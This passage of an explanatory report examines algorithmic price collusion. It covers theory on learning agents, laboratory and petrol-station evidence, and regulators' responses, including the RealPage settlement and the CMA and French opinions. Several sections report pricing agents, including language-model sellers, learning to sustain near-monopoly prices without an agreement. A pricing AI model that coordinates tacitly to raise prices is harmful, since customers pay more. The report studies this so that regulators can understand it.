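1/N + ∫ (from 1/N to 1) 1/(Np) dp = (1 + ln N)/N

| Number of sellers | Highest market price with one holdout |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.20 |
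| 100 | 0.06 |

Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium that reaches this limit in a long game with a fine price grid. Their more general result covers any holdout that was earning no more than the median seller. In that case the limit is up to twice as high, but it still falls as the market grows.

With M holdouts, the market price is at most M/eᴹ⁻¹, however many agents remain. This bound is 0.74 for two holdouts, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. At least one holdout earns no more than 1/M of the market price, and the reasoning in step 3 then applies to that holdout. The bound holds whichever sellers switch, and it does not require the agents' rules to be in equilibrium.

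A second holdout can nevertheless raise the price customers pay. In one equilibrium that Collina and colleagues construct, the agents charge 0 to punish a single seller that undercuts them, but don't respond if several start undercutting at once. One holdout therefore brings the price down to 0, but with two holdouts that follow particular no-regret strategies, the price is 0.74.

The single-holdout result also fails if the seller that switches was earning the most. Suppose one seller charges just under 1 and serves the whole market. The others charge 1 and sell nothing, because each would set off a price war if it undercut. If the seller serving the market starts pricing by hand, it has no reason to change its price, so the price stays high.

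The theorem also barely restricts prices in the two-seller markets used in most experiments, since a limit of 0.85 allows prices close to the monopoly level. The assumption that agents are in equilibrium is doubtful, since the audited Q-learners could have earned 17.5 percent more on average. But in a larger market, such as one with ten sellers, a departure from equilibrium of that size would raise the limit only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.37.

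The remaining agents' knowledge matters far more. Collina and colleagues also let the agents form a new equilibrium after learning which seller has switched and what strategy it uses. The agents can then keep charging 1, punish only each other and ignore the seller that switched, which charges just below 1. The market price stays near the monopoly level however many sellers there are. In the simplest version, the seller that switched takes all the profit. With at least four sellers, other equilibria let the agents keep a share.

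### An entrant that faces a learner

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues start from the opposite situation, in which one incumbent already uses a no-regret algorithm and an entrant then chooses its own pricing rule. If both sellers used no-swap-regret algorithms, each would end up earning almost nothing.

Suppose the entrant instead picks a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round, regardless of what the incumbent charges. If the incumbent charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. To avoid regret, it must charge about 0.5 in nearly every round. The entrant then makes the sale in half the rounds, at an average price of 0.25. On average, the entrant earns 0.125 per round, the incumbent earns 0.25, and customers pay 0.375.

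Any entrant that earns at least as much as it would from random pricing must push the price up, because the average price customers pay equals the two sellers' combined profit. The incumbent also gains, because an entrant that earns c per round must charge at least c/2 in at least a share c/2 of rounds. The incumbent could therefore have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, and since it has no regret, it earns at least about that much. This guarantee is only 0.002 when c is 0.125, but the incumbent earns far more in the example.

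The entrant can do better with more carefully chosen odds. In 37 percent of rounds it could charge 1, and in the rest it could draw a price between 0.37 and 1, with odds that would earn the incumbent the same profit at any price in that range. If the entrant charges 1 very slightly more often than this, the incumbent settles just below 1. The incumbent then makes the sale whenever the entrant charges 1, and the entrant makes it in the other rounds, at an average price of 0.58. On average, each earns about 0.37 per round and customers pay about 0.74. This result matches the best fixed odds that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed for grids of up to 200 prices, although they have no general proof of the figure.

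The entrant makes no threat, because its prices don't respond to the incumbent's. If the incumbent's algorithm is no-swap-regret, neither seller could noticeably raise its profit by switching to another algorithm. This challenges the view, shared by Calvano and colleagues, that high prices without rewards and punishments must come from a failure to optimise.

In the standard duopoly, the entrant would not need to randomise, because the higher-priced seller still keeps some customers. If the entrant always charged 1.65, the demand formula implies that a no-regret incumbent would settle at about 1.55. The entrant would earn 0.24 and the incumbent 0.30, compared with 0.22 each at the Nash price, and Δ would be about 0.4.

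Whether real entrants would behave this way is less certain. An entrant that installs an ordinary learning algorithm may earn almost no profit, and it would have to notice that random pricing could have earned more. The result also depends on the number of learners being small. The limit of M/eᴹ⁻¹ applies whatever the other sellers do, so an entrant facing five no-regret incumbents in the simple market cannot push the price above 0.09.

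### Q-learners that lock in a high price

Q-learners fit neither model well, because they are often out of equilibrium and are not guaranteed to have low regret. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove that Q-learners keep charging a high price after exploration ends if every seller's table meets two conditions. First, the high price has the highest value in both the row for the prices just charged and the row for all sellers charging the high price. Second, no other price in the latter row has a value above what the seller would earn by charging the high price forever.

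In the standard duopoly with δ at 0.95, charging the monopoly price forever is worth 0.3375/(1 − 0.95), or 6.75. Suppose a seller's table lists a value of 7.00 for the monopoly price and 6.80 for undercutting. The seller starts at the monopoly price, but the listed value of that price falls toward 6.75 as the seller keeps charging it. Once that value drops below 6.80, the seller undercuts. If the table's value for undercutting were 6.60, the seller would never try it.

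Either condition can hold even if undercutting would be profitable. Chica and colleagues show that sellers whose tables start at zero can lock in a high price because they all happen to choose it throughout exploration and so never learn what undercutting would earn. With two sellers and 15 prices, the minimum probability of lock-in that their proof guarantees is at most 1 in 50,625, so the proof shows that lock-in can happen but not how often. Sellers can lock in the Nash price in the same way if it earns them a profit.

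Because the conditions must hold for every seller, one seller that ranks another price first is enough to move the market away from the high price. Chica and colleagues note this implication but do not work out where prices go next. The next prices depend on parts of the remaining seller's table that it has not been using. Suppose a newcomer charges 1.66 while the remaining seller charges 1.925. If the remaining seller's row for those two prices is still all zeros, it picks its next price at random. If its table encodes grim trigger, it switches to the Nash price. If its table ranks 1.925 first in every row, it keeps charging 1.925 at first, although the newcomer earns about twice as much.

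A single undercut may also do little to change what the remaining seller has learned. Suppose that in the row of its table for when both sellers have just charged 1.925, the entry for 1.925 is 6.75 and every other entry is zero. If the row it moves to next is all zeros, an update with a learning rate of 0.15 lowers the 6.75 to about 5.77. The seller would still choose 1.925 the next time both had just charged it, so high prices could return if the newcomer charged them too.

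### Why one entrant lowers prices and another raises them

The models differ in whose rule comes first, who adapts to it, and what each seller is trying to maximise.

| Model | Whose rule comes first | Who adapts | What each seller maximises | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout among unaware agents | The agents' | The holdout learns from the agents' prices | Agents: long-run profit in a market of agents. Holdout: profit against the prices it sees | Falls, especially with many sellers |
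| Holdout among aware agents | The holdout's | The agents choose new rules to suit the holdout | Agents: long-run profit given the holdout's strategy. Holdout: as above | Can stay near monopoly |
| Entrant facing a learner | The incumbent's | The entrant chooses a rule to suit the incumbent, which then learns from its prices | Entrant: total profit given how the incumbent learns. Incumbent: profit against the prices it sees | Rises |
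| Q-learners and one different seller | The Q-learners' tables | The Q-learners keep updating their tables | Q-learners: estimated long-run profit. Different seller: anything | Leaves the old level, direction unknown |

The first and third models both contain a seller that learns without regret, so this kind of learning cannot by itself explain why prices fall in one and rise in the other. The difference comes from how that seller's rivals chose their rules. The unaware agents' rules have to make switching unprofitable, and that keeps prices low for a seller that switches anyway. The entrant has no cartel to protect and chooses its prices to profit from the incumbent's learning, and it profits most when the incumbent charges a high price. When the agents know about the holdout, they are in the same position as the entrant, and high prices become possible again.

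A holdout may therefore protect customers only until its rivals update their software. This is consistent with Lamba and Zhuk's model, in which firms know their rival's current rule when they revise their own, and prices rise. Even in a large market, one seller that prices by hand protects customers little if the others can detect it and redesign their agents. Several no-regret sellers protect customers much better, because the limit on the price then holds whatever their rivals know.

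## Evidence from people and from real markets

Laboratory experiments and field studies have complementary gaps. In the laboratory, researchers decide who plays whom, but the players are people choosing between two actions. Field studies cover real pricing software, but they rarely record which program a firm uses or when it changed.

### Changing partners in the laboratory

Most of the experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round the game continues with a fixed probability, so players never know which round is the last.

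Duffy and Ochs (2009), in *Cooperative behavior and the frequency of social interaction*, kept some players in fixed pairs and matched others at random. The results went against Kandori's theoretical suggestion that community enforcement could make even randomly matched players cooperate.

Random matching is only one kind of turnover. *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that changing partners helped cooperation in networks where ties change in response to how partners behave. A player who can be dropped for defecting has a reason not to defect. Competing sellers can't drop a rival that undercuts them, so random matching is the closer comparison for a market.

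### People and Q-learners in the same game

Partners can also change more slowly, after a whole game instead of during it. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with Q-learners in a game of this kind. Each player earns 25 if both defect and a reward R if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12. The human data come partly from earlier studies and partly from new sessions with 240 participants. Each of them played up to 15 games, keeping the same partner within a game and then meeting another from a group of ten.

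The Q-learners first trained in fixed pairs until neither learner in a pair had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds. In another test, they changed partners within groups of ten after every game, as the people did. The table shows how often players cooperated when R was 40.

| Chance that the game continues (δ) | Average rounds per game | Confidence needed to cooperate | People | Q-learners, same partner | Q-learners, changing partners |
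|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 72% | 21% | 0% | under 10% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 27% | 60% | 0.4% | under 10% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9% | 80% | 39% | under 10% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% | 83% | 55% | between 10% and 55% |

For people, δ also determines how long a partnership lasts, so their column can be read as a test of turnover. Under grim trigger, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation once δ reaches (50 − 40)/(50 − 25), or 0.40, almost the same as the 0.39 in the standard duopoly. When partnerships lasted two rounds on average, δ was above this threshold, but people cooperated only 21 percent of the time.

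The threshold in the third column may explain this. It is the lowest probability of meeting a grim trigger player at which cooperating is worthwhile, if all other players always defect. In a two-round partnership, the loss from cooperating with a defector in the first round is large relative to the possible gain from cooperation, so a player needs to be 72 percent sure that a stranger plays grim trigger. According to Kasberger and colleagues, a 2018 survey by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that people cooperate less when this threshold is higher. Fast turnover can therefore reduce cooperation well before it removes the incentive to cooperate. Once partnerships last ten rounds, doubling their length makes hardly any difference.

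The Q-learners cooperated much less when their partners changed. At δ = 0.90, they cooperated less than 10 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people under the same matching rule. In another test, two Q-learners repeatedly restarted the game with each other, and their cooperation stayed close to its original level, so the restarts alone don't explain the drop. Training with ten learners also takes longer, and Kasberger and colleagues don't rule out that this contributed.

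Differences in strategy help explain the gap. In the games most favourable to cooperation, 83 to 95 percent of people used some form of grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Both normally begin by cooperating, so two strangers who use them cooperate from the first round. Q-learners with a fixed partner often learned a different strategy, which cooperates only after a round in which both players defected. Two such learners alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, which works only if their moves stay synchronised. This strategy disappeared in groups of ten with changing partners, where most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger.

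People don't always cooperate more than Q-learners. With the same partner, R at 40 and δ at 0.95, Q-learners that explored fifty times as much cooperated 85 percent of the time, slightly more than people. With R at 32, Q-learners with the same increase in exploration cooperated 8 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people. The gaps in the table between people and the original fixed pairs at δ = 0.90 and 0.95 are not statistically significant, because the Q-learners' results varied widely between runs. In a laboratory market, Tobias Werner found that pricing algorithms can be more collusive than people.

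These results suggest that turnover may not affect language-model agents the way it affects Q-learners. People bring general ideas about cooperation to each new partner, and a language model may do so too. But cooperation is easier to find in a game with two actions than in a market with 15 prices.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report each price change within a minute, and comparison sites and apps then publish it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records from 2016 to 2018 to study pricing software that became widely available to stations in 2017.

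The records don't show which stations bought the software, and firms rarely reveal this, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. The researchers therefore looked for abrupt changes, or breaks, in each station's pricing. A summary by two of them, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), lists four measures: how often a station changes its price, how fast it responds to rivals, and how strongly it reacts to oil prices and to local weather. The researchers count a station as an adopter if its clearest breaks in at least two of these measures fall within four weeks of each other. Most of the breaks date from the summer of 2017.

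Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would adopt. A brand's support makes adoption cheaper for its stations but should not depend on conditions at any one of them.

The method changed between a 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues and the accepted version, and so did some of the estimates:

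| | 2021 draft | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Stations classed as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Effect of adoption on a station's margin | +9% | +15% |
| Effect on margins when all stations in a small market adopt | +38% (two stations) | almost +40% (two or three stations) |
| Effect when only some of them adopt | none | no increase |

In the draft, the 38 percent rise amounted to 3.2 cents per litre. In an earlier working paper, Assad put the increase at 28 percent, so the exact size is uncertain. But in every version, margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

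Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete. A year is far too short for a program that starts with no information, since the original Q-learners would have needed about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Vendors say their programs first train on past data, which would shorten the process.

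When two rival stations had both adopted algorithmic pricing, each also became more likely to answer the other's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. If the stations were simply competing faster, they should respond faster to both cuts and increases, because a short-sighted seller's best price rises and falls with its rival's. The one-sided response is therefore better evidence of deterrence than a price cut alone would be, though it could still come from a price-matching rule that a programmer wrote rather than from learning.

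### How far the petrol study can be trusted

The researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, which is the study's most obvious weakness. A station could change its pricing habits for another reason, and one that adopted before 2016 would look like a non-adopter. If these errors were unrelated to margins, they would probably make the effect look smaller. A more serious concern is that a brand might introduce software and a new pricing policy at the same time, because the method would attribute the effects of both to the software. In the draft, margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode area, which is evidence against this explanation. However, a new policy aimed specifically at local rivals could still explain the pattern.

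Germany is also an unusual market. Prices are published quickly, which makes every undercut visible, and since 2015 Shell stations had offered loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Leaving out Shell and its direct competitors didn't change the main findings in the 2021 draft. Price transparency applied to every station, so its effect can't be checked in a similar way. The researchers had no sales data, so they measured margins rather than profits.

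Nobody outside the industry knows which software the German stations used. Harrington (2024) writes that they widely adopted a program from the Danish company a2i Systems, and a trade magazine reported in 2017 that the program was available in Germany. But a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. The company's published description is of a neural network that predicts results from prices, traffic and other conditions, and it doesn't mention random experiments. Assad and colleagues note that programs which only learn from rivals' past prices and maximise current profit cannot reach collusive equilibria, whereas Q-learners can. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise margins, but it doesn't confirm that this happens through the mechanism in the simulations.

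The study also provides little evidence about mixed markets, although Keppo and colleagues cite it in support of variety. The stations that didn't adopt were presumably still setting prices by hand or by simple rules, so the study compares markets by how many stations had adopted pricing software, not by whether those stations used similar programs. Two stations with programs from different vendors would both count as adopters. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that the data cannot separate the effect of rivals choosing the same program from the effect of their choosing different ones.

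The adoption of pricing software is the closest thing to turnover in the study. When one of two stations replaces its old pricing method, the other faces a new kind of rival, and margins stay where they were. When both have switched, margins rise after a long delay. These results show how high margins form after a change, but they reveal little about whether those margins would survive another change of software, because most adoptions date from mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, which leaves about six months of higher margins in a typical market.

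### Online sellers with different repricing speeds

According to Lee, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that when only some online sellers have faster pricing technology, prices rise for all sellers.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains how this can happen. A seller that changes its prices slowly knows that a faster rival can undercut any price it sets before it can respond. The slow seller has little to gain from a low price, so it charges more and accepts losing some customers. The fast seller then charges slightly less than its rival but still more than the competitive price.

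In the standard duopoly, the outcome would be almost the same as when an entrant always charges 1.65 and a no-regret incumbent settles just below that price. The slow seller has the entrant's role, and both sellers earn more than at the Nash price.

Changing partners would probably not lower these prices. Neither seller relies on a threat or on habits learned with a particular rival, and a new rival with the same speed as the old one would face the same incentives. Prices would fall only if turnover changed the difference in speed, for example if the slow seller bought a faster program. Even then, two fast programs might keep prices high in another way.

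It isn't clear why one-sided adoption had no such effect at German petrol stations. Stations without the software may already have been changing prices often enough that the software gave little advantage in speed. Lee also cites Leon Musolff, who found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. These patterns resemble the simulated price cycles more than the effects of a speed advantage, but they don't show what happens when a seller changes its program.

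### A breakdown that petrol retailers repaired

People can also rebuild coordination after it fails. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes retailers that used to raise their prices together on a fixed day. This coordination broke down into a standoff, with one retailer keeping its prices low while another kept its prices high, so drivers could save money by comparing prices.

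The leading retailer ended the standoff by raising prices at a few stations first. Once competitors matched them, it continued the increase over several days. Smaller retailers had less reason to hold out, because margins at the bottom of the price cycle stayed close to zero however long they waited.

A fall in prices after a disruption may therefore be temporary even if the old way of coordinating never works again. The leading retailer solved the problem by changing how it coordinated, whereas a Q-learner can only revise the values it assigns to prices and situations already in its table. A language-model agent might be able to propose a new pattern through its prices, as one agent in Luo and colleagues' experiments did when it repeatedly offered a high price.

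### Data that would answer the question

The most useful records would show when each firm changed its software vendor. Researchers could then see what happens to the margins of two high-margin rivals when one of them switches. If high prices depend on strategies that a particular pair of programs learned together, margins should fall soon after the switch and perhaps recover as the programs adapt. If high prices depend on a difference in speed or on a simple matching rule, switching to a program with the same features should have little effect on margins. Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to conduct a census of petrol-pricing software, which could be a starting point if the authorities repeated it often enough to catch switches.

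Retraining dates would give a cleaner test, because the firm and the vendor stay the same and only what the program has learned changes. The test would need to distinguish updates to one seller's program from updates to both, because a general update from a vendor that supplies two rivals might reset both programs at once, which could have a different effect from replacing one program.

Entry is harder to interpret because a new competitor normally lowers prices even when there is no collusion to disrupt. Firms also prefer to enter markets where margins are already high, so markets with and without entry differ from the start. It would be better to compare how much prices fall after entry in markets with pricing software and in similar markets without it. A change of owner at an existing station would be even more useful if the new owner brought its own software, because the number of competitors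 would stay the same.

The reason for a change also matters, because a firm may switch vendors after its margins have fallen, and a later recovery could have happened anyway. Studying changes that a station didn't choose, such as when a vendor closes or a brand signs a contract for all its stations, would avoid much of this problem. Researchers would also need to know whether the new program kept learning after its release, since that determines whether prices could recover.

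Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that commercial use of language-model sellers was too recent to provide large-scale public data. Vendor records alone would not be enough for these agents, because a firm can keep the same vendor and model but change the prompt or clear the history, and its agent may then behave like a newcomer.

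## What competition authorities have said and done

Competition authorities can already act against many uses of pricing software, because the law depends less on how high a price is than on how rivals arrived at it. Authorities have won cases or settlements over price agreements that firms used software to carry out, and over pricing tools that rivals shared. A shared tool may use one firm's confidential data to set another's price. The law has much more difficulty if each firm runs its own agent and the agents reach high prices without any contact between the firms. Most experiments on learning agents concern this case.

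### Software that carries out an agreement

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites its 2016 case against two online poster sellers in its blog post *AI and collusion* (2026). The sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The law firm Bristows writes in *Is your use of pricing algorithms putting you at risk* that one seller faced a fine of over £160,000. The other avoided a penalty by reporting the cartel.

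The CMA has no doubt that such conduct is illegal. The software only makes the cartel easier to run, because the firms have less need to communicate. Replacing the software would not have ended the poster cartel, since the sellers could have given another program the same instruction.

### Rivals that share a pricing tool

Rivals can break the law through a shared tool even if they never speak. In Eturas, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016, Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through the same online booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message announcing a 3 percent cap on discounts and changed the software to match. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, a form of coordination that falls short of an agreement. An agency could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that it had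 publicly distanced itself from the cap or reported it to the authorities.

A firm could therefore be liable for staying silent, but only after receiving a message. Two pricing agents that only observe each other's prices receive no comparable message for their owners to object to.

According to the CMA, UK law also covers indirect exchanges of information through a third party such as an algorithm provider. In March 2026 the authority announced that it suspected Hilton, IHG and Marriott of sharing sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, and that it was investigating whether this broke the law. The law firm TLT describes the case in *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

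The US case against RealPage examined how the software works in much more detail. RealPage recommends rents to landlords, and the US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the proposed settlement, the Department describes its allegations that landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and separately agreed to use software that they knew would align their pricing. The Department also says that rules in the software, called guardrails, overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

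RealPage's three main models predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, or an existing tenant to renew a lease. The US Department of Justice's case against RealPage was about pooled information and the product's design, and the Department did not need to show that any program had learned to collude by trial and error.

The table gives the main terms of the settlement, which the Department filed in November 2025.

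| Part of RealPage's business | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | The software uses only the owner's own private data and public data, with limited exceptions |
| Training the models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force |
| Local detail | The three existing models cannot distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on sensitive private data cannot distinguish areas within the country |
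| Limits on price changes | Limits must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord sets its own |
| Recommended rents | Landlords must be free to reject them, and each sets its own rules for accepting them automatically |
| Contact between landlords | RealPage stops surveying the market for private data and stops hosting discussions of pricing strategies |
| Oversight | A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the Department can add up to 18 months |

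The settlement sets different rules for calculating rents and training models. When the software calculates the rent for a building, it cannot use a nearby competitor's private data. It can still use a model trained partly on that competitor's old leases. The limits on the age and local detail of the training data are meant to prevent the model from learning much about current conditions in one local market.

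To illustrate the rule on price limits, suppose the software lets a rent rise by 5 percent a week but fall by only 2 percent. A rent that goes from $1,000 to $1,050 in one week then needs three weeks to come back down, even if demand returns to normal at once. With equal limits, rents can fall as fast as they rise.

One exception applies when a building has less than two years of data and its owner has no comparable building with two years of data. RealPage can then borrow private data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. It also cannot use the same borrowed data for two buildings in one area that have different owners. The US Department of Justice explains that this would give competitors a way to align their prices.

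The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked how the settlement's terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules (*AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, 2026). The question is fair because competing landlords can still use the same software with the same underlying models. The government told the court that the settlement fully resolves the problem (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

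The approval set no precedent on whether the conduct was illegal. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that RealPage consented without a trial or admitting anything.

The Department has also pursued the landlords. Greystar, the largest in the country, settled before RealPage did. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports in *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price Fixing Case Against RealPage* that Greystar must stop using algorithms that generate recommendations from competitors' sensitive data, and must accept a court-appointed monitor if it uses another company's pricing algorithm without the required certification. The monitor requirement could slightly discourage Greystar from changing vendors. The Department has since filed settlements with two more landlords, Willow Bridge and Pinnacle, and explained each in a further *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

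States and cities have passed their own rules. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the tool's recommended price. A 2025 New York law prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendations of software that combines data from several owners. San Francisco and several other cities have also restricted rent-setting software.

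All of these measures address shared tools or shared data. Two landlords who each ran a separate learning program using only public rents would comply with the data rules in the RealPage settlement. The simulated sellers reached high prices with no more information than that. Rules on confidential data may therefore end a serious abuse without affecting what these learning programs do.

### High prices without an agreement

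The CMA describes two ways firms could reach high prices without an explicit agreement. In one, firms use algorithms that react predictably to the market, for example by following a price leader and punishing price cuts. In the other, advanced AI systems told to maximise profit learn to coordinate, although nobody intended it.

The UK's ban on anticompetitive agreements applies to predictable algorithms only if the firms' conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice. But the CMA may be able to deal with coordination through a market investigation, in which it would not have to show that the firms had reached a common understanding.

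The CMA mentions this power only in connection with predictable algorithms, but the same reasoning could apply to agents that learn. If no common understanding is necessary, it shouldn't matter whether a programmer wrote the response to a price cut or an agent learned it. The power might also cover high prices that no threat sustains, such as those that spontaneous coupling could produce. But the CMA gives no example of a market investigation into pricing algorithms, and it would still have to show that some feature of the market harms competition.

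Finding such cases would also be harder than finding a cartel. The CMA offers a reward of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels and has extended its leniency policy to firms that exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm. These incentives depend on somebody knowing about the collusion. If two agents reach a high price by themselves, the firms' employees may see only that profits have improved.

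The CMA is therefore also screening markets for algorithmic collusion and has built the expertise to examine the systems themselves. Screening can find prices that look too high or move together too closely, but it cannot establish why by itself. The simulations suggest that similar prices can have quite different causes.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set their prices. This rule establishes who is responsible for an infringement, but it does not make similar prices an infringement. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission has confirmed several investigations into algorithmic pricing and data-driven coordination but has not yet issued an infringement decision in this area.

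California's law leaves the same gap. Its broad definition of a shared tool might cover two sellers that use the same vendor's agent to respond to each other's public prices. However, an investigator would still have to prove an agreement or coercion, and there would be neither if the sellers had chosen the agent independently.

### France's opinion on AI agents

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, considered agents more directly in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). The opinion covers the whole market for AI agents, from model access to online shopping. The authority gathered about 40 contributions in a public consultation. In the opinion, it does not rule on whether any firm has broken the law.

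Several firms told the authority that agents might collude in online shopping. They said the risk depends on agents taking on a larger role, setting prices and choosing which products to promote for sellers, and negotiating prices and recommending products for buyers. One online retailer warned that optimisation could lead to lasting alignment of prices even if nobody intended to collude.

The Autorité de la concurrence says that sellers' agents could coordinate tacitly, particularly on prices, if only a few different agents are in use. The market for AI agents in general is already concentrated, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together holding more than 84 percent of it worldwide in May 2026. That figure does not measure how many firms use the same agent to set prices.

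The authority's concern about having few different agents is reasonable, but the experiments only partly support it. In Lee's markets, profits depended as much on which models the sellers ran as on how many different models there were.

The Autorité de la concurrence concludes that algorithmic collusion is not currently a realistic prospect because agents cannot yet negotiate or truly represent buyers in a purchase. Shopping through agents was also not available in France when the Autorité published its opinion.

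These reasons apply to negotiations between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and have little to do with coordination among sellers. Fish and colleagues' language-model sellers reached high prices with no buyer's agent and no negotiation. A retailer could use such an agent today, before shopping agents arrive. On ordinary pricing software, the authority cites its 2019 study with Germany's Bundeskartellamt, which noted that online retailers might use identical pricing algorithms.

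*AI agents*, an English-language press release from the Autorité de la concurrence, lists the opinion's six recommendations, none of which is specifically about collusion. The authority wants governments to apply existing rules fully before writing new ones, and to make any new rules at EU level. It also asks competition authorities to watch investments and partnerships between large technology companies and rival agent developers. Other recommendations concern fair access to the marketplaces that distribute models, better information for users, and open technical standards for shopping agents.

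The recommendation most closely related to turnover is that users should be able to switch agents without losing much information or functionality. At present, the longer an agent works for a user, the more it adapts to that user and the harder it becomes for the user to switch.

### What the CMA asks firms to do

The CMA gives firms more practical advice, mostly as steps to consider. Firms should train staff in how competition law applies to algorithms and should not share confidential information with rivals, directly or through a consultant or software company. They should also make sure that a rival's confidential information does not influence the prices their software recommends, even if they never see that information themselves. A firm that can reasonably expect this to be happening may be breaking the law, even if no one has told it.

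These steps address shared data. For language models, the CMA also warns that a traditional audit of the algorithm may not be enough. It suggests testing how the model responds to different prompt wordings and adding explicit instructions not to collude.

Fish and colleagues' experiments give good support to the advice to test different prompt wordings. Two innocent-looking prompts led to very different prices, and a lawyer who only read the prompts would probably have approved both. To find the difference, a firm would have to run the agent under several wordings and compare the prices.

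It is less clear why a firm would act on the results. If one wording leads to higher prices and more profit, a firm that has no agreement with its rivals has a commercial reason to choose that wording and possibly no legal reason to avoid it. The advice is most useful to a firm that already wants to avoid the risk.

In March 2026, the CMA also published *Agentic AI and consumers*, a paper mainly about consumer protection. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), the CMA recommends that agents have clear limits and prompts, and that people have an effective way to override them. It also wants users to be able to move their data between services. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* that the paper raises the possibility of "agentic collusion", in which several businesses use agents whose pricing weakens competition.

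An override protects customers only if someone has a reason to use it. The freedom to reject a recommended rent under the RealPage settlement matters because a landlord may want to fill an empty flat by charging less than the software suggests. But an owner is unlikely to override an agent that has found a more profitable price.

### The case for caution

Authorities have reasons not to restrict learning agents more tightly. In *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024), the CMA says that pricing algorithms can bring substantial gains. They can adjust prices quickly when costs, supply or demand change. The CMA also says they can lower a firm's costs and make it easier to enter a market, and a new competitor may lower prices more than a rule about software would. Personalised prices can let some customers afford a product they would otherwise go without.

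There is also little evidence of harm from agents that reach high prices on their own. The CMA cites many theoretical papers and simulations but only two studies of real markets, the one on German petrol stations and Musolff's on Amazon sellers. It describes the field as young and lacking an overall consensus. The petrol study found higher margins but could not show that learned collusion caused them. A regulator that banned learning software on this evidence could lose the software's benefits without removing the cause of the high margins.

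The prohibition would also be difficult to write. The law can forbid a firm to share its data or agree on a price. If a firm has done neither and keeps its price high because its rival does, an authority would have to say what the firm should charge instead. A rule about how firms design or test their agents would avoid this problem, but the authority would need to know which designs lead to high prices.

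Waiting for proof from real markets also has a drawback, because that proof may take a long time to arrive. Outside researchers usually have to infer which firms use pricing software, but an authority that can demand documents could find out directly, without restricting the software.

### What the measures would do to partners and programs

The CMA's post, the Autorité's recommendations and the Justice Department's list of the RealPage terms do not include any proposal to lower prices by rotating agents, replacing them or erasing what they have learned. The table compares the main measures.

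| Measure | High prices without an agreement | Entry or variety among vendors | Retraining, resets or rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA's 2026 post | Describes the risk, and a market investigation might reach it | Cites research that more agents, and more diverse ones, can lower the risk | None |
| Autorité's 2026 opinion | Describes the risk but sees little scope for it yet | Links the risk to having few different agents, and recommends easier switching | None |
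| EU guidelines of 2023 | Hold firms responsible for their algorithms but do not ban similar prices as such | None | None |
| RealPage settlement | Not covered | Limits shared data and is meant to help competing software | Restricts the data used in training |
| California's AB 325 | Requires an agreement or coercion | None | None |
| New York's 2025 law | Covers only software that combines owners' data | None | None |

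The RealPage settlement's rule on borrowed data comes closest to requiring variety. It prevents two competing owners in the same area from basing their rents on the same substitute data, but both can still run the same program.
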